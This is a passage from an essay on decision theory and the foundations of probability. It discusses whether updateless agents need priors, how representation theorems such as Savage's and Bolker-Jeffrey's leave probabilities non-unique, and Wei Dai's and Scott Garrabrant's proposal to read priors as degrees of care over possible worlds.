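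Because the proof is the same, cousin_it's claim needs the same assumption about mixing. For example, two agents might have three joint policies to choose from. The first is worth 2 to each agent, the second is worth 1 to one agent and 10 to the other, and the third reverses those values. If the agents can't randomise, the first policy is Pareto-optimal, but it doesn't maximise aU + bV for any positive a and b. If they can toss a fair coin to choose between the other two policies, both will prefer the toss to the first policy, provided each values the toss at its average of 5.5. Agents that supposedly have no probabilities therefore need one for the coin. Broome observes that Harsanyi's own proof assumes objective probabilities known to everyone, and that each of the other published proofs depends on a particular version of expected utility theory.

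The claim also requires U and V to contain more information than a ranking of lists. Replacing U with its cube leaves its ranking unchanged, so an agent acting alone behaves the same. But the replacement can change how the sum aU + bV ranks the lists, so the sizes of the differences in U matter. Economists usually define these sizes through the agent's preferences between lotteries, which again involve probabilities.

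Even with mixing, a and b may not determine what the merged agent does, because several compromises can tie for the highest aU + bV. cousin_it suggested breaking ties with another utility function, and choosing at random which functions to give the merged agent. jessicata replied that choosing at random among the corner points is enough, and they agreed that the extra step is unnecessary if the number of options is finite.

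Where the claim holds, it also covers agents that disagree about the facts. Suppose the first agent's U includes a probability of 0.9 for rain, the second's V includes 0.1, and a equals b. If it rains, the merged function gives the first agent's utility nine times the weight of the second's, so the merged agent mostly serves the agent that expected rain, although it has not updated. abramdemski describes a theorem by Andrew Critch in which the weights on the parties change by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. He compares this to a betting market in which the parties stake their influence instead of money.

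A reader asked whether someone with unusual preferences and bad beliefs would end up with no say. abramdemski agreed that they would, and thought this might be too harsh. One defense is that nobody should stop people from betting away their own influence. But a party that no longer gets anything from the arrangement has no reason to keep cooperating.

Pivato and Tchouante (2022) show that a group can avoid these bets. They apply the Pareto condition only to prospects whose probabilities everyone almost agrees on, in a limiting sense. The group must then maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but the condition doesn't require the group's beliefs to depend on its members' beliefs. Agents that have only U and V can't use this solution directly, because it requires separating each party's utilities from its beliefs.

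The same reasoning applies to one person's competing values. *A fungibility theorem* argues that someone can get more of everything they value by optimising a suitable weighted sum of those values. Its addendum credits Dai and other commenters with pointing out that which sums improve on the person's current policy depends heavily on their beliefs.

### Events that the agent controls

The complete class theorem and the merging result both assume that an agent should accept any Pareto improvement. Scott Garrabrant doubts that this holds for events the agent controls. Pareto arguments compare two rules world by world, holding each world fixed, and this comparison can be misleading if the agent's rule affects which world occurs.

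The truth of the sentence "The agent assigns this sentence a probability below 1/2" depends on the agent's own probability. If the agent's penalty is the squared distance between its probability and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), assigning 1/2 makes the sentence false and gives a penalty of 1/4. If the sentence stayed false, assigning 0 would reduce the penalty to 0. But assigning 0 would make the sentence true and raise the penalty to 1. Garrabrant concludes that the usual argument for Bayesian probability applies only to facts that neither affect the agent nor depend on it.

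Combined outcomes avoid part of this difficulty, because each entry in a list already includes the effects of the whole policy. One only has to define the worlds by facts outside the agent's control. In the transparent Newcomb problem, "the large box is full" can't be one of the worlds, since the agent's policy helps determine whether it is true, but Omega's rule for filling the box can be part of a world's description.

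In the comments on his post, abramdemski thought the harder question was whether the theorem makes sense for self-referential sentences. He wasn't sure Garrabrant's claim made sense for them either. cousin_it suspected that an answer would require replacing ordinary logic, because even a standard theory of arithmetic is "already updateful", in that someone using it can learn that a sentence is true. He had no idea what an updateless replacement would look like.

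abramdemski also mentioned bargaining as a case in which an agent might rightly refuse a Pareto improvement. Suppose someone offers the agent $1 out of $10, and both get nothing if it refuses. Accepting makes both better off, but others will have little reason to offer more to an agent known to accept any amount. UDT can explain the refusal, because a policy of refusing low offers may produce better ones. The apparent improvement compares two responses to an offer that has already been made, and leaves out how the agent's policy affected the offer.

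### What is left of belief

An agent with no probabilities can still know things. In the discussion under *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Dai said that a UDT agent doesn't necessarily have separate beliefs and values, or at least has beliefs only about mathematical facts, which it needs to work out what each policy would lead to. Vladimir Nesov disagreed. He identified an agent's beliefs with what it knows from observation, and thought it misleading to identify them with the prior. He counted as values whatever doesn't change with observation, which for an expected-utility maximiser includes the prior as well as the utility function. Dai agreed that one can divide a UDT agent this way, but thought that people draw the line closer to the division between probability and utility.

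On Nesov's account, a commuter without probabilities knows that the forecast was for rain and uses that knowledge to look up what to do, but has no opinion about how likely rain is. One could ask for betting odds, though if the commuter's preferences aren't separable, the odds may depend on the stakes and on what happens in worlds with a different forecast.

Dai thought human preferences were clearly at least approximately separable, and wondered why. Nesov suggested that people can't work out all the consequences of what they care about, so they treat events as independent wherever they see no connection. Dai replied that a short program for generating random numbers could produce preferences that contain very little information and are still far from separable. Nesov answered that even those preferences wouldn't distinguish between arrangements of the air molecules in a room. Dai still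 thought that the particular structure of human preferences needed explaining.

He did suggest a practical advantage of having probabilities. If two people have the same prior and trust each other, one can tell the other how likely something now seems without passing on all the evidence. Two agents that have only utility functions over combined outcomes would have to exchange their observations, because neither has a probability to report.

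They would also lose a way of criticising each other. Dai observes that people see beliefs as right or wrong more than they do values. Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, for example, would have an AI replace humanity's mistaken beliefs but treat its values with much more respect. Suppose someone stakes their savings on a coin landing heads 20 times in a row. Ordinarily we would say they have misjudged the odds. If they have only a utility function over combined outcomes, we can check whether they have misremembered what they saw or miscalculated what their policy leads to. Otherwise, we can say only that they care more than we do about what happens in the world where the coin lands heads every time.

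## One set of preferences, many pairs of probability and utility

Even if an agent's preferences over combined outcomes have the form of expected utility, more than one prior can fit them, provided the utilities change to match. How much the priors can differ depends on what the agent ranks.

### The same bets at different odds

In Savage's framework, the standard one in economics, an agent ranks acts. An act assigns a consequence, such as a sum of money, to every state the world might be in, so it is the same thing as a combined outcome. Savage proved that preferences satisfying his axioms fit exactly one set of probabilities, so an agent's choices seem to reveal its beliefs.

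Suppose an agent gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, and its utility equals dollars. It values a bet that wins $30 on heads and loses $20 on tails at 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20, or 5. If we change the probabilities to 0.8 for heads and 0.2 for tails, and multiply every utility on heads by 0.625 and every utility on tails by 2.5, the bet is worth 0.8 × 18.75 − 0.2 × 50, which is still 5.

Each multiplier is the old probability divided by the new one, so the two changes cancel and every act keeps its value. As Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, the same method works for any other probabilities, as long as every state has a probability above zero both before and after the change. The first agent, who thinks the coin is fair, always makes the same choices between acts as the second, who thinks heads is four times as likely as tails but cares four times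 as much about a dollar on tails as on heads.

Savage gets a single probability function only by assuming state-independent utility, meaning that a consequence is worth the same in every state. This is often false for people. Someone may refuse to bet on falling ill because they think illness is unlikely, or because they would have little use for the money if they were ill.

Savage's axioms exclude some kinds of state-dependence. One axiom requires the agent to rank consequences in the same order in every state, which excludes an agent that prefers an umbrella to sunglasses in the rain and sunglasses to an umbrella in the sun. Another requires that the size of the prize not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. But the agent that multiplies all its utilities on tails by 2.5 satisfies both axioms, because it has the same preferences between acts as the agent that thinks the coin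 is fair.

The economist Edi Karni concludes in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that state-independence has no behavioural content. Even if a probability measure would describe an agent's beliefs, the claim that Savage's probabilities are those beliefs is untestable. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, by Karni and Schmeidler, gives axioms for preferences whose utilities depend on events and whose probabilities are not unique. It then offers a reason from economic theory for selecting one set of probabilities. That reason may identify the most useful prior for an economist, but showing that the agent believes it would require a further argument.

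Baccelli illustrates the problem with an example from Schervish and colleagues, in which the probabilities depend on the currency. Suppose a euro will be worth a dollar if a coin lands heads and half a dollar if it lands tails. An agent is indifferent between getting a euro on heads and getting a euro on tails. If a euro has the same utility in both states, the agent's probability of heads is 1/2. At these exchange rates, the agent is also indifferent between a dollar on heads and 50 cents on tails. If utility is instead proportional to dollars, at the same rate in both states, the agent's probability of heads is 1/3.

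Before Savage, Frank Ramsey tried to start from an event that the agent doesn't care about in itself. If the agent is indifferent to swapping the prizes attached to that event and its opposite, the event should have a probability of 1/2. Baccelli replies that this follows only if each prize is worth the same whether or not the event happens, which is the assumption in question.

Choices reveal more if the agent can influence which state occurs, a situation economists call moral hazard. Imagine a skilled coin-tosser who can raise the probability of whichever side it has bet on to 0.6. To redescribe this agent, we would have to multiply its probabilities of heads by some number r and its probabilities of tails by some number s, with matching changes to its utilities. The new probabilities must add up to 1 after either bet, so

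0.6r + 0.4s = 1

0.4r + 0.6s = 1

The only solution is r = s = 1, which changes nothing. Developing Jacques Drèze's 1961 idea, Baccelli proves that an agent's choices determine its probabilities if its acts produce as many linearly independent distributions as there are states. He assumes that influencing the states takes no effort and that utilities don't also depend on the act.

Baccelli shows that the choices of some ambiguity-averse agents reveal their beliefs even without such influence, which had seemed necessary. If an agent thinks the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, and judges each bet by its worst case, it uses 0.4 as the probability of heads for a bet on heads and 0.6 for a bet on tails. These distributions give the same two equations.

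The method doesn't always work. In Hanany and Klibanoff's version of Ellsberg's urn, the set of priors has only two extreme points for three colours, so we can change the probabilities without changing the agent's choices. If we multiply utilities by 2/3 on black and 4/3 on the other colours, we can raise the probability of black from 1/3 to 1/2 and lower the range for red from 1/4–5/12 to 3/16–5/16, even though the agent knows that a third of the balls are black. Baccelli also warns that a set of priors inferred from choices may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as beliefs. His method can't identify the probabilities of an agent that maximises ordinary expected utility and can't influence the states.

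### Ranking events instead of bets

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory that does not separate states from consequences, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker found axioms for it. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) gives reasons to want such a theory. Savage counts a refreshing swim with friends as a consequence, but how good the swim is depends on the chances of getting cramp and drowning. Savage's agent must also rank gambles that nobody could set up, such as one that yields fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions by how much it would like them to be true, and keeps its actual beliefs about what causes what.

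Write V(A) for the utility of a proposition A. If A and B can't both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The utility of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true. A preference ranking determines suitable probabilities P and utilities V if it meets certain conditions. One of the two distinctive conditions, averaging, requires "A or B" to lie between A and B in the ranking.

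The second, impartiality, concerns a test for whether two equally good propositions are equally likely. The test is to join each of them by "or" to a third proposition that is better or worse than they are, and check whether the two results are equally good. Impartiality requires the test to give the same answer whichever third proposition one uses. The ranking must also be complete and continuous, and every proposition must be divisible into more specific ones.

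Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, discusses both the existence and the uniqueness of these numbers. They are usually not unique. If P and V represent an agent's preferences, so do

P′ = P × (cV + d)

V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d)

for suitable constants a, b, c and d. Suppose an agent's team is equally likely to win or lose its next match, every way of winning is worth 1, and every way of losing is worth −1. To divide these two cells further, toss a fair coin that the agent doesn't care about. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, the numbers change as follows.

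| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Win, or lose with the coin on heads | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.875 | 2/7 |
| Win or lose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lose, or win with the coin on heads | 0.75 | −1/3 | 0.625 | −2/5 |
| Lose | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Both descriptions give the same order of preference. On the first, the agent thinks the teams are evenly matched and would mind losing as much as it would enjoy winning. On the second, it expects to win but would mind losing three times as much as it would enjoy winning.

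This works in general because multiplying the two formulas gives P′V′ = P(aV + b). A proposition's value is the average of the values of its parts, weighted by probability, so it changes by the same formula as they do. V′ increases with V as long as ad − bc is positive. For P′ to be a probability, cV + d must also be positive for every proposition and equal 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true. The example meets these conditions because ad − bc is 1, and cV + d runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and equals 1 for "win or lose".

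If c is 0.6 instead, the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2 and the utilities become 0.625 and −2.5, the same changes as in Savage's framework. But Savage's framework allows any probabilities above zero, while here only c is free once one has chosen a unit and a zero for utility. For example, if a win, a draw and a loss are equally likely and worth 1, 0 and −1, the transformation can shift probability between winning and losing, but the probability of a draw must stay at 1/3.

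Raising the probability of a draw to 1/2, lowering those of a win and a loss to 1/4 each, and adjusting the utilities by Savage's method would change some preferences. "Draw, or win with the coin on heads" and "win, or lose with the coin on heads" were both worth 1/3, but would now be worth 4/15 and 4/9 respectively. Savage's agent never has to rank such propositions, so its preferences constrain its probabilities less.

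The possible values of c depend on how extreme the agent's utilities are. In the match with two results, c can be anything between −1 and 1, so the probability of winning can be anything between 0 and 1. If some proposition were worth −1,000, c would have to be below 0.001 to keep that proposition's probability positive, and if another were worth 1,000, c would have to be above −0.001. Each proposition's utility must be finite, but the utilities may still be unbounded. If they are unbounded in both directions, c must be zero, so cV + d is 1 everywhere, P′ equals P and the probabilities are unique. If they are unbounded only above, c can still be positive, and if they are unbounded only below, c can still be negative.

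Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* describes the result geometrically. Adding a multiple of P to a multiple of P × V gives a new way of assigning weights to propositions. If every such assignment without negative weights is a multiple of P, the agent's probabilities are unique. Otherwise, the transformation gives other probabilities that fit the same preferences.

### Nesov's argument

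Vladimir Nesov uses the transformation to argue that neither probability nor utility is more objective than the other. He rescales the agent's utilities so that they are all positive and average 1, then multiplies each cell's probability by its utility. The products add up to 1, so they form a second measure that is formally a probability, which Nesov calls "shouldness". The utility of a proposition is its shouldness divided by its probability, and both measures update on new information in the same way.

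In the match with two results, the rescaled utilities are 1.5 for winning and 0.5 for losing, so the shouldness is 0.75 for winning and 0.25 for losing. These products of probability and rescaled utility in the first description are the probabilities in the second, listed in the table as transformed probabilities.

According to Nesov, an agent's preferences still limit which probabilities it can adopt. Preferences and probabilities together fix the agent's utilities, apart from the choice of unit and zero, and preferences and utilities together fix its probabilities. He also shows that some preferences are impossible with given probabilities, whatever the utilities. For example, an agent might prefer a win to a draw, but prefer "draw or lose" to "win or lose". This makes sense if wins are rare. If a win is worth 10 and has probability 0.1, a draw is worth 9 and has probability 0.5, and a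 loss is worth 0 and has probability 0.4, then "draw or lose" is worth 5 and "win or lose" is worth 2. If all three results were equally likely, no utilities could produce these preferences. On Nesov's account, probabilities therefore carry part of the information about what an agent prefers.

This conclusion is weaker than cousin_it's. Nesov treats the prior as part of the agent's preferences, but he still needs two measures to represent those preferences. The argument also requires preferences that satisfy Jeffrey's averaging formula, and those of an agent that ranks lists by their smallest entry might not.

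The transformation changes the agent's utilities as well as its probabilities, so it doesn't favour values over probabilities. The utility of "win or lose" was halfway between those of winning and losing, but is now three times as far from the utility of losing as from that of winning. Someone who denies that there is a fact about the agent's probabilities, because its preferences don't fix them, should also deny that there is a fact about how strong its desires are, which leaves only the order in which it ranks propositions.

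Nesov applies his argument to agents whose way of deciding is already given. Someone who knows a good deal about the world but has only a vague idea of how to act doesn't yet have a complete ranking. He allows that probability would be much more of a separate concept for such a person.

### Whether beliefs exist apart from choices

These results show that agents have no particular probabilities only if an agent's credences, or degrees of belief, consist of nothing more than its preferences. Meacham and Weisberg argue against this view of credences in *Rejecting Representationalism*. A representation theorem, such as Savage's or Bolker's, proves that one can describe certain preferences as maximising expected utility, but not that an agent with those preferences actually has the probabilities and utilities used in the description.

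The other example is Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility until he acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires while keeping his own preferences. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although his beliefs and desires have changed. Defining "belief" as whatever the theorem assigns would avoid the mismatch, but the word would then no longer refer to what Holmes believes.

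jessicata's objection to the complete class theorem relied on the same distinction, which also helps cousin_it. Preferences alone can't show that an agent has credences, and they can't show that it lacks them.

Lyle Zynda defended a position between these two. According to Meacham and Weisberg, he held that the only real features of an agent's beliefs are those shared by every representation that fits its preferences. The agent may really consider rain more likely than snow, but there is no fact about how much more likely. This is a response to a kind of non-uniqueness that goes beyond the choice of prior. Replace each of the agent's probabilities p with

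f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2

A probability of 0 becomes −1, 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.75 becomes 2. These numbers break the laws of probability, but an agent with such credences could still make the same choices by converting each credence f back to a probability with the formula 1 − 1/(f + 2) and then calculating expected utility.

Meacham and Weisberg use f against a proposal by David Christensen. Christensen argued that an agent should prefer that a prize depend on the more likely of two events, and that if the agent's preferences also satisfy the usual axioms, its credences must obey the laws of probability. But f keeps events in the same order of likelihood, so an agent with the credences f produces meets both requirements even though those credences break the laws of probability.

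Meacham and Weisberg argue against Zynda that explanations of what people think and do often depend on how large a difference in credence is. You would decide instantly whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. You might hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one, because those two credences are much closer. Zynda's view also implies that there is no fact about whether one person is more confident of something than another. And it poses a problem for the usual Bayesian account of why seeing a white shoe supports "all ravens are black" only very slightly. Meacham and Weisberg don't offer their own definition of credence, and expect psychologists will have to work out what it is.

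Christensen gave a different argument against reducing beliefs to preferences in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (1996). Suppose a belief counts as a strong belief in P partly because of its usual connections with other mental states. Someone who strongly believes P will normally pay a lot for a ticket that wins a prize if P is true, and will normally also strongly believe "P or Q". The laws of probability can be a standard for beliefs only if people sometimes strongly believe P without strongly believing "P or Q", since otherwise there would be nothing to criticise. Christensen sees no reason why someone couldn't also strongly believe P without being willing to pay a lot for the ticket.

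Christensen then imagines agents who have beliefs about the world but no preferences. If one of them thought P more likely than "P or Q", it would be making a mistake, and the mistake couldn't be in its preferences. He still regards bets as a good way to measure credences. Someone who is 75% confident of having sausages for dinner should, other things being equal, consider odds of three to one fair. He thinks the belief justifies such bets but does not consist in a willingness to make them. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek also oppose defining credence by preference and suggest treating credence as a basic concept.

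Someone who thinks an agent needs only values can accept all this. Christensen's examples show that an agent can have credences without preferences, while cousin_it claims that an agent doesn't need credences to choose. The two claims conflict only if an agent needs to do more than choose, such as explain why it expects rain or judge whether a measurement supports a theory. An accurate forecast is useful for these purposes even if nobody acts on it.

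One can also start with probabilities and derive preferences from them. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Kenny Easwaran takes dominance as the most basic requirement on preferences and adds conditions for when an agent should be indifferent between acts. One simple condition is that swapping the prizes on two equally likely events makes no difference. If heads and tails are equally likely, $10 on heads and $1 on tails is then as good as $1 on heads and $10 on tails. The second bet dominates $0 on heads and $9 on tails, so the first bet is also better than $0 on heads and $9 on tails. Neither dominance nor the agent's own choices would have settled this comparison without the judgement that heads and tails are equally likely.

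Easwaran's theory recovers all the decisions of ordinary expected utility theory, and also yields decisions in some cases where expected utilities are infinite or undefined. It needs assumptions about as strong as the usual ones, so it doesn't prove that probability comes first. It suits people who already think probability comes first, such as those who justify the laws of probability by appealing to accuracy. Savage derives probabilities from preferences and Easwaran does the reverse, so here too, deriving one from the other doesn't settle which is more basic.

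### Beliefs that are unreasonable

Economists often call both tastes and beliefs rational if they are internally consistent. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) argue in *Rationality of Belief* that this misses a difference between the two. Liking the smell of tobacco isn't irrational, but believing that smoking is harmless is. Someone who buys a painting may be wrong about how likely it is to be stolen, but not about whether they like it more than another.

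Their main example is a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he updates by Bayes' rule and concludes that his professors aren't clever enough to understand him. He is deluded, even though he may satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

Suppose he were slightly less sure, with a credence of 0.99. Savage's method would let us lower this to 0.5 if we also multiplied his utilities by 1.98 in the states where he is brilliant and by 0.02 in the others. His choices between acts would then also fit a student who thinks the chances are even but cares 99 times as much about how things go if he is brilliant. The first student has misjudged the evidence, while the second has unusual priorities. To find out which he is, we could ask whether failing surprised him and what he now thinks of his professors' judgement. If he has a credence, it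 should help to explain his answers as well as his choices.

Gilboa and colleagues also argue that consistency can be too much to require. Many economists expect a rational agent to have a prior over a space of states so detailed that each state specifies the answer to every relevant question. Savage, half in jest, described an act in such a setting as a strategy one adopts once and for all before being born. A UDT agent chooses its policy in much the same way. Unlike UDT's proponents, Gilboa and colleagues consider updating on such a space almost beyond criticism, but they see no rational way to choose the prior. Any information that might help is already part of the description of the states, so the prior has to represent what the agent believed before it had that information.

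This limits how far their point about unreasonable beliefs applies to UDT. We can criticise the smoker because there is evidence that smoking is harmful, but a UDT agent's prior comes before all evidence. We can still object to a prior that, like the student's, rules out a possibility so completely that no observation could restore it. But Gilboa and colleagues' argument gives no reason to call one prior more reasonable than another when both give every possibility some weight.

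## All possible worlds, weighted by how much one cares

A UDT agent's prior comes before all evidence, so no observation can show that it is right. Wei Dai suggests that the prior may represent how much the agent cares about what happens in each possible world, rather than what it believes. On his proposal, every possible world is real. The UDT formula stays the same, but P no longer measures how likely anything is.

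Caring about a world is different from wanting it to be real. Someone who cares nine times as much about the worlds where a coin lands heads would rather have a dollar in those worlds than in the others, but they aren't hoping for heads. A wish to survive belongs in the utilities, which answers an objection from one of Dai's readers that caring about living until tomorrow doesn't normally mean giving death a probability of zero. Someone who gave death a weight of zero wouldn't care what happens in the worlds where they die, for instance whether their children inherit anything.

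### Four readings of a prior

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai lists four interpretations of the weights, all of which he had considered or held at some point, and objects to each.

| What is real | What the weights mean | Dai's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| One possible world | Beliefs about which world is real | The choice of real world seems arbitrary, and since most possible worlds are lifeless, we would have to be very lucky to be alive |
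| All possible worlds | Beliefs about which world one is in | Before observing anything, one has no reason to favour any world, but the weights can't all be equal |
| Possible worlds, to different degrees | How real each world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
| All possible worlds | How much one cares about each world | It seems arbitrary which worlds one cares about more |

If only one world is real, or some are more real than others, we know nothing about the process that made them so and can't use it to work out the weights.

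The weights can't all be equal because there may be infinitely many worlds. Suppose there is one for every whole number. If each has the same weight above zero, the total is infinite, and if each has a weight of zero, the total is zero. Some readers suggested spreading the weight evenly over a continuous range, as one can with the numbers between 0 and 1. Another replied that an even spread over that range becomes uneven when the range is mapped onto all the real numbers, so one must choose what counts as even.

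Dai thinks arbitrariness is the main problem for all four readings, because any exact prior already contains some information. Even if evolution has built useful information into our genes, Dai trusts the resulting prior only to the extent that evolution resembles Bayesian updating, which would need a prior of its own.

He leans towards treating the weights as degrees of care because this interpretation best accommodates arbitrary weights, as people may be allowed arbitrary values. He also says this could be described less favorably as just adding another hard problem to those already classed as "values", where it may never be solved.

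A reader asked why anyone needs an interpretation if all of them lead to the same actions. Dai answered that the interpretations suggest different ways of looking for the right prior, and different decision theories. In counterfactual mugging, for example, an agent that has seen tails still has a reason to pay if its weights measure how much it cares about each world, but not if they are beliefs about which world it is in.

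### Caring more about simple worlds

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known candidate for a prior that comes before all evidence. It treats everything an agent might observe as the output of a computer program, and halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. For example, if a law on which the sun rises every day until next June and never again takes 20 more bits to write than a law on which it rises every day, it gets about a millionth of the weight.

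The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Solomonoff's prior uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. There are many such machines, and each can imitate any other using a translating program. If the translator is c bits long, switching machines can change a program's weight by a factor of up to 2ᶜ. Predictions made with different machines converge given enough observations. But the prior is supposed to apply before any observation, and Dai asks where the information about which machine to use came from.

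In a 2014 dialogue, Scott Garrabrant argued that a preference for simple worlds could replace a belief in them. One speaker hears that a doomsday device threatens creatures that have evolved in the Game of Life, a simulated universe in which a grid of cells changes by a simple rule. He hopes they survive, and still does after hearing that nobody will ever run the simulation, because he wants those mathematical laws to lead to long and interesting lives. Then he learns that the rules of their universe take millions of bits to describe. He still hopes they survive, but much less strongly, because he finds it more beautiful when a complex world comes from simple beginnings.

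This preference leads to the same decisions as a simplicity prior. Suppose building a shelter reduces utility by 1 unit, and having it adds 10,000 units if the sun stops rising next June. Someone who considers that world a millionth as likely as the ordinary one values the shelter at about 0.01 units and doesn't build it. Garrabrant's speaker thinks both worlds exist but cares a millionth as much about the one where the sun stops rising, so he values the shelter the same and doesn't build it either. When the other speaker asks whether he really expects to see simple things, he says that he prepares for them because his actions matter more to him in simple worlds, and asks how that differs from expecting them.

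The other speaker also asks why the world looks so simple if simple worlds don't exist to any greater degree than complicated ones, since that seems extremely unlikely. The view's defender replies that "unlikely" already assumes a measure over worlds, which he denies. This is consistent, but it leaves the order we see with no explanation beyond the fact that some observers see it.

In *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (2014), Benja Fallenstein, writing as Benya, doubted that anyone's care falls off so steeply with a world's complexity. In the post's example, a bell rings and everyone on Earth hears a voice announce that all mathematically possible worlds exist equally. If the voice takes 100 extra bits to describe, the simplicity weighting gives a world with the voice about 10⁻³⁰ of the weight of the same world without it.

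One could act as if existence were a real distinction until one hears the voice, or sees something equally disorderly, and only then start acting on Garrabrant's view. This plan seems rather good to Benya, because a single disorderly event doesn't make a world that much less important, and ignoring existence could be a serious mistake if it does turn out to mean something. If care followed simplicity exactly, though, the plan would be silly, because one would behave correctly only in worlds that hardly matter.

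Taken literally, though, this intuition would make an agent plan mostly for miracles. A voice could say any of many things, each in a different possible world. If each of these worlds mattered half as much as the orderly world, a thousand of them would together outweigh it 500 to 1. Even if all the one-miracle worlds together had only half the orderly world's weight, the agent would act as if a miracle had a probability of one third. Hardly anyone acts like that, which suggests that people care very little about any particular disorderly world.

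Garrabrant had felt the same doubt, but on reflection thought he might care about simplicity that much. He described the weights in a way that makes them look impartial. He represented each world by an infinite string of bits, made up of a program followed by random bits that the program may or may not read. A 3-bit program begins one in 8 strings, and a 10-bit program begins one in 1,024. Someone who cares equally about every string therefore ends up with Solomonoff's weights.

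He also anticipated the reply that if a program never reads the rest of its string, all the strings that begin with that program describe the same world, and further copies of a good world may add less and less value. Sleeping Beauty's odds likewise depended on whether a second chocolate adds less value than the first. Garrabrant suspected that the intuition of diminishing value comes from comparisons within one world and shouldn't apply between worlds that never interact. Benya answered that none of this affected the original point about a single disorderly event.

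Dai was wary of making simplicity a standard for what to care about. In his view, the original case for Solomonoff's prior was only that it can't differ too much from the right prior, whatever that is. Similarly, a human brain holds a finite amount of information, so nobody can distribute their care too differently from some such prior. An agent using Solomonoff's prior may therefore look reasonable to us while having the wrong values.

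"Too different" is a loose limit, however. If a computable weighting takes k bits to write down, Solomonoff's prior gives every world at least about 2⁻ᵏ times the weight that the computable weighting does. When k is 1,000, that factor is around 10⁻³⁰¹. A brain can easily store a weighting that concentrates on whatever worlds its owner likes best.

### Worlds where one's wishes come true

A reader of Dai's 2009 post asked whether, on the care reading, a creationist and an atheist differ only in taste. Dai replied that rationality has no role in choosing the initial weights, and that moral philosophy would have to guide that choice, as it already does for utility functions. Once an agent has its weights, though, which decisions are right depends on them according to rules, and a decision isn't right just because the agent thinks it is.

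The reader then pointed out that under a simplicity prior, horrible things can happen to people, including death. If there is no fact about which world is real, the reader asked, why not adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, under which everything happens to work out as one would like?

Dai answered that this isn't the reader's actual prior. The reader also cares about worlds where things go badly and wants to make them better. Switching to wishful weights would be like changing one's utility function to give everything infinite utility.

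Suppose a $1 lottery ticket pays $1 million in one world out of ten million, and an agent cares equally about all of them. With utility equal to dollars, buying the ticket is worth −$0.90. If the agent cared only about the winning world, buying would be worth $999,999. But the agent has to use its present weights to decide whether to switch to caring only about that world. By those weights, switching and then buying is worth −$0.90, so the agent doesn't switch.

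This works only for an agent that already has sensible weights. The reader also asked why anyone should spend effort on the difficult worlds when there are infinitely many where one wins easily or by default. In worlds where one wins by default, nothing one does makes any difference. An agent that gives 99.9% of its care to worlds where it is happy whatever it does, and 0.1% to worlds like ours, will still carry an umbrella here, since only the 0.1% affects the choice. Wishful weights change behaviour when the desired outcome depends partly on what the agent does, as when winning the lottery requires buying a ticket. Someone who cared only about the worlds where their ticket wins would be right, by their own values, to spend all their money on tickets.

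Dai thought real wishful thinking has a different source. Evolution didn't produce a rational decision process, and part of the brain rewards people for expecting good things, even if they reached the expectation through faulty reasoning. A wishful thinker therefore miscalculates what their own prior implies. If so, most of the wishful thinking we see is an error even if a prior measures how much one cares about each world.

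He then asked what you would do if someone gave you a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real and that you must make decisions according to how much you care about each. Would you start putting all your money into lottery tickets? If your behaviour would hardly change, perhaps you already care more about simple worlds. The reader called this a good point that needed more thought.

The test shows that the reader's weights aren't wishful, but it doesn't show that they express care. Someone might leave their money in the bank because they still expect to lose, whatever they now think about other worlds. The reader raised this later in the exchange by asking what they would experience. They had tried wishing for things when they were younger, and it hadn't worked. They took their memories as evidence that their experiences would keep following a simplicity prior, and admitted this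 was close to saying that only one simple world is real.

Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Benya's post, argued that adjusting one's values to fit makes the theory too easy to defend. Suppose someone believes that a teapot is orbiting between Mars and Jupiter, and that the universe is large enough for everything physically possible to happen somewhere. They could defend their belief in the teapot by caring only about the copies of themselves whose solar systems contain one. Kokotajlo suspected that Garrabrant didn't really value simplicity, and only wished he did because it would save an elegant theory. He predicted that Garrabrant would go back to valuing every world equally if someone proved that simple worlds really exist more.

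Garrabrant agreed that he would drop his own weights if he learned of objective ones, and saw no inconsistency in this. An agent needs one weight for each world, subjective or objective, and multiplying the two would be double counting. He also conceded that no objective principle separates his weights from the teapot believer's. To him, simple worlds matter more in the same way that killing is wrong, and neither would stop being true if he changed his mind.

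Kokotajlo counted this against the theory. If almost any view can recover normal behaviour in this way, then it is no evidence for Garrabrant's view that it can too. He imagined two camps whose different simplicity priors lead them to predict different results from an experiment in a huge particle collider. If those priors express how much each camp cares about different worlds, the camps disagree about ethics, and the result can't settle the disagreement. The losing camp can say that it never made a prediction, and that it is in a more complicated world than the ones it cares about most.

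Both camps see the same result, so they may well agree about what to do next. But the camp whose prediction failed needn't admit that its earlier weights were wrong. Scientists normally count a long record of failed predictions against whoever made them. On the care reading, such a record shows only that the forecasters live in a world they gave little weight to.

### Bigfoot in the next room

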